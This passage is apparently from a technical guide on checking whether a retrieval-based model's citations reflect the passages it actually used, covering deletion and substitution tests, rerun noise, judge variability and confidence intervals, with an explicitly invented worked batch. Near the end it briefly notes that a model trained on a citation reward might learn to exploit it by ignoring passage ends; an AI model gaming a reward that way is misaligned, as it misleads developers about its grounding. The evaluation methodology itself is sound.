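Few testers can freeze parts of a network, and most don't need to. They can run the simpler tests in order, from least to most effort, and stop once they have their answer.

### The steps in order

| Step | New answers per claim | When to stop | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the question and the rule for a changed answer, then rerun the original prompt | 1 or more | If the answer keeps changing, record it as undecided | How often the answer changes by chance |
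| 2. Ask with no documents, then with unrelated ones | 2 | Continue whatever the result | Whether memory can supply the answer |
| 3. Delete the cited passage | 1 | If the answer changes | The passage was needed |
| 4. Keep only the cited passage | 1 | Continue whatever the result | The passage is enough, if memory is not |
| 5. Remove every path to the fact | 1, plus the search for copies | If the answer changes | The answer depends on the fact being in the documents |
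| 6. Substitute the value everywhere | 1 | Here, unless the exact source matters | The model follows the documents, keeps the old value, or neither |
| 7. Look for evidence of which copy the model used | Several, or access to the network | If the evidence conflicts, report the source as unknown | Evidence for one copy, seldom proof |

The first step is to define what counts as a changed answer, because a loose rule can hide a change. The scorer that Yuan and colleagues used accepts decimals within 1% of the reference, so it once accepted 6.31 for 6.29. It requires whole numbers to match exactly, which matters for years because a 1% margin would allow an error of about 19 years. EVICT treats two answers as the same if they share at least 70% of their distinct words. "The bridge first opened to traffic in 1931" and the same sentence with 1932 share seven of their nine distinct words, or 78%,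 so this rule would miss the changed year. It is safer to compare the value itself.

Some answers are too long for that, so testers often ask another model to judge whether two versions agree. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two such judges reversed 2.8% and 7.9% of their verdicts on repeated trials, even with randomness turned off. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows that uncorrected judge scores can produce false findings even when the judge agrees closely with people. Testers can correct the estimate by having people label a random sample of at least 15 items.

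The run without documents needs its own instruction because a model told to use only the documents may decline to answer from memory. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a model that answered 83.7% of questions correctly without passages but declined to answer in all 147 runs when given three irrelevant passages and the usual instruction.

Unrelated passages can also help. *Evaluating Compressed Memory* (2026) reports an average word-overlap score of 19.4 with no document, 24.8 with a passage from another question, and 29.9 with the passage retrieved for the question. About half of the improvement did not require the right passage. Running both versions shows whether the model lacks the answer or is only following the instruction.

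Everything else in the prompt should stay the same. In *RealCompanion* (2026), changing only the heading above a list of earlier chat messages shifted how often a model used them by 10 to 14 percentage points. Abbas and colleagues found that the share of claims attributed to memory rose from 5.4% to 12.6% when the prompt included four worked examples instead of none.

### A batch of 100 answers

Suppose a tester collects 100 correct answers to 100 different questions, each with one citation. These are invented results.

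| Result | Answers | What the tester can report |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the cited passage changes the answer | 40 | The cited passage was needed |
| Only removing every path changes it | 35 | The answer depends on the documents, but the exact source is unknown |
| It survives every removal but follows the substituted value | 15 | The model follows the documents when they contradict its memory, but the exact source is unknown |
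| It survives every removal and keeps the old value | 8 | The model probably answered from memory |
| It survives every removal, and substitution gives neither value | 2 | Undecided |

A tester who stopped after deleting the cited passages would see 60 unchanged answers and might call 60% of the citations unfaithful. The full test shows that 8% of the answers came from the model's memory, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 15%.

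That estimate assumes that the model uses the same source whether or not the documents contradict its memory. It also assumes that none of the first 75 answers came from memory, although the tester never ran the substitution on them. When Abbas and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, the model kept the old number after the substitution for 6 of the 205 claims it could not produce without passages. At that rate, it would keep the old number for about two of the 75, so it is worth running the substitution on a sample of them.

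Some of the eight answers may not come from memory either, because a tester who overlooked a copy would probably miss it in both the removal and the substitution. If the model could not give one of these answers without documents, the tester should search for a missed copy before attributing the answer to memory.

The least certain group is the 50 answers that depend on or follow the documents but did not need the cited passage. The model may have used that passage, another one or both. In the 15 cases that needed a substitution, it may also have answered from memory at first and then followed the documents once they were edited. Even if all 40 needed passages were sources and all eight old values came from memory, the number of faithful citations could be anywhere from 40 to 92, and the tester should report that range.

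If each prompt runs once, the batch requires 545 new answers: 100 reruns, 200 without the right documents, 100 with the cited passage deleted, 60 with only that passage, 60 with every path removed and 25 with a substituted value. Finding the copies may take more calls than that. The automated search by Yuan and colleagues makes one call to extract the fact and up to 33 more to check blocks of text, so the 60 answers could require up to 2,040 short calls.

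### Measuring noise before counting changes

AlHamidi, Khanbayov and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity Is Not Repairability*, show why the reruns matter. They tested an agent that retrieves frames from a long video, turns them into text and answers questions from that text. When they scrambled the frames, the answer changed in 63.9% of replays. But it also changed in 34.6% of replays with the frames intact, so scrambling accounts for only about 29 percentage points.

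An average over many questions can be reliable when the result for one question is not. If d is the chance of a change with the evidence destroyed, s is the chance with it intact, and the tester runs each version k times, the measured difference has a standard error of

√[(d(1 − d) + s(1 − s)) / k]

With the averages above, this is 0.39 for three runs and 0.21 for ten, compared with a true difference of 0.29. In the experiment, 250 of the 372 questions that showed no difference after three runs of each version showed one after ten. Judging a single citation may therefore take many more runs than estimating an average for a batch.

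Models that answer directly from documents can be much steadier. Given identical inputs, GPT-6.1 Sol switched between right and wrong answers on only 3% of Yuan and colleagues' control questions. At that rate, about two of the 40 changes in the batch would be due to chance.

Testers who use probabilities also have to measure how much those probabilities vary between runs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that probabilities near 0 or 1 barely vary, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 vary significantly. A small leave-one-out score may therefore be meaningful when the answer's probability is near 0 or 1, but not when it is in the middle range.

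### Checking the edits

Pairing each deletion with a random removal of equal size adds 160 answers for the batch. If the random removals change 5% of answers, the tester should report that figure beside the 40%. Khan and Bhuyan conclude from their no-planting control that testers should generally report how often the outcome occurs without the edit, rather than assume it is zero.

The tester also has to check that the fact is gone. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes altered cell data for testing AI agents that do research. During development, one agent discovered a swap from a file name stored inside a compressed file. The researchers then passed every file, including the originals, through the same software, and recalculated the relevant statistic to confirm that each edit had worked. With documents, the tester can similarly search the final prompt, including titles,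 captions and file names, for the value in every format. Facts that occur only once can serve as a further check, as they did in the masking experiment.

Testers should set the pass mark for these checks, the threshold for a changed answer, and the number of runs before they see any results. AlHamidi and colleagues sent a question to a second model whenever destroying the evidence changed the answer no more often than leaving it intact. This rule raised accuracy by 3.26 points with three runs of each version. With ten runs, it selected fewer questions and raised accuracy by less, although the scores were more precise.

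Khan and Bhuyan specified their main outcome in writing before scoring and labelled an unplanned average as exploratory. They also reported that their samples gave an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about seven points between models. Without that figure, a reader might take "no significant difference" to mean no difference.

### Intervals and missing cases

The interval of 4% to 15% is a Wilson interval, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends for small tests. The textbook formula gives about 3% to 13% for 8 out of 100, but it fails when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. If none of 25 answers came from memory, it would give an interval of 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval would be 0% to 13%.

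These formulas assume each answer is independent, but several claims from one response share a prompt and tend to succeed or fail together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains how to correct for such clusters. *GYROval* (2026) shows that the variance grows by a factor of 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the average number of claims per cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. If the 100 claims came from 25 responses with four claims each and a correlation of 0.3, the factor would be 1.9. The batch would be equivalent to about 53 independent claims, and the interval would widen to about 3% to 18%.

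A common alternative is the bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many random resamples of the data. Khan and Bhuyan resample whole questions, and the *evalci* (2026) software can do the same. But in Arawjo's simulations, bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly every setting with fewer than 100 items. Yuan and colleagues bootstrapped the results of their masking experiment from 25 to 32 answers per model, so their already wide intervals may still be too narrow. For a small batch, the simplest solution is to test one randomly chosen claim per question and use a Wilson interval. Arawjo recommends the Bonett-Price interval for comparing two tests on the same answers, which accounts for the pairing.

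The two undecided answers should stay in the total. The tester can then report that 8% of the answers came from memory, or 10% if both undecided answers also came from memory. The report should also state how many questions it took to get 100 usable answers. On one of Khan and Bhuyan's sets of 499 questions, the untrained baseline model declined 149 and answered 35 in the wrong format, leaving 315. Their models declined between 15% and 52% of the questions, depending on the model and the set. A rate based only on the remaining answers may not hold for the questions a model finds hard.

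### Choosing the test by its purpose

Someone auditing citations has to weigh missed problems against false alarms. Abbas and colleagues show that flagging a claim is worthwhile only if

precision > 1 / (1 + c)

where precision is the share of flags that are right and c is the cost of missing a memory claim divided by the cost of a false flag. In the batch, flagging all 60 citations whose deletion changed nothing would catch the eight memory claims with a precision of 13%. That pays only if a miss costs more than 6.5 times as much as a false flag. Flagging only the 25 answers that survived every removal raises precision to 32%, and a miss then has to cost just over twice as much. An auditor who cares about every post-rationalised citation can't do this calculation, because nobody knows how many there are among the other 50.

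The decision to abstain depends on whether the evidence is sufficient, so it doesn't require identifying which copy the model used. A rule that, like EVICT, withheld every answer unaffected by a single deletion would suppress 60 correct answers in the batch. *Twin Worlds* (2026) instead substitutes names or values in the evidence and abstains if the answer doesn't change to match. This method had the best F1 score on FEVER with all three models tested. In the batch, it would withhold eight to ten correct answers, which may be acceptable where the operator wants no answers from memory.

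Training can reduce the need for such tests when a model answers. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) trains a model on a series of prompts for the same question. The model learns to abstain when it has only one of two necessary facts, answer when it has both, and keep its answer when redundant evidence is added.

Benchmark builders search for copies only once, so the search can be slow, but any copy they miss will distort every later score. Yuan and colleagues tested four search tools on questions with a copy of the evidence on another page. Counting only the marked pages understated by 13 to 24 points how often the tools ranked valid evidence first. Giving credit for copies also reversed 11% of the pairwise rankings among 65 systems that cite evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th, because the original scoring had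 favored systems that cite many passages. Yuan and colleagues recommend marking every passage that states a fact and reporting which questions a masking filter removes.

When training a model, developers can tolerate noise in individual results but not a consistent error that the model can learn to exploit. *Evidence-RL* (2026) trains a model to answer questions about images and rewards it when its answer is less likely with the evidence hidden than with other regions of the same size hidden. The choice of what to hide matters. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) measured how much more a model relied on supporting evidence than on other text. The score was only 2.1 when random text was hidden during training, and −20.5 when only irrelevant text was hidden.

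When the prompt contains copies of the evidence, hiding only one would give the model little reward for finding the right evidence, so developers should hide all the copies together. Khan and Bhuyan propose a different signal, which penalizes the model whenever planted words change a citation. The model might learn to ignore the ends of passages unless developers vary where they plant the words.

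### When one deletion is enough

If deleting a passage changes the answer more often than chance and random removals do, the passage was needed, and no later test can overturn that. A single deletion is also enough to show what will happen if one document is withdrawn while the others stay.

An unchanged answer can also be good evidence that the model did not use a passage, if copies are rare and the model can't answer without documents. Yuan and colleagues found copies for only 4% of questions whose evidence was a single figure. For a new collection, a tester can search by hand for copies and combinations on 30 randomly chosen questions. If the tester finds none, the 95% interval for the share of questions that have them still extends to 11%. The tester should report that upper limit with any conclusion based on single deletions.
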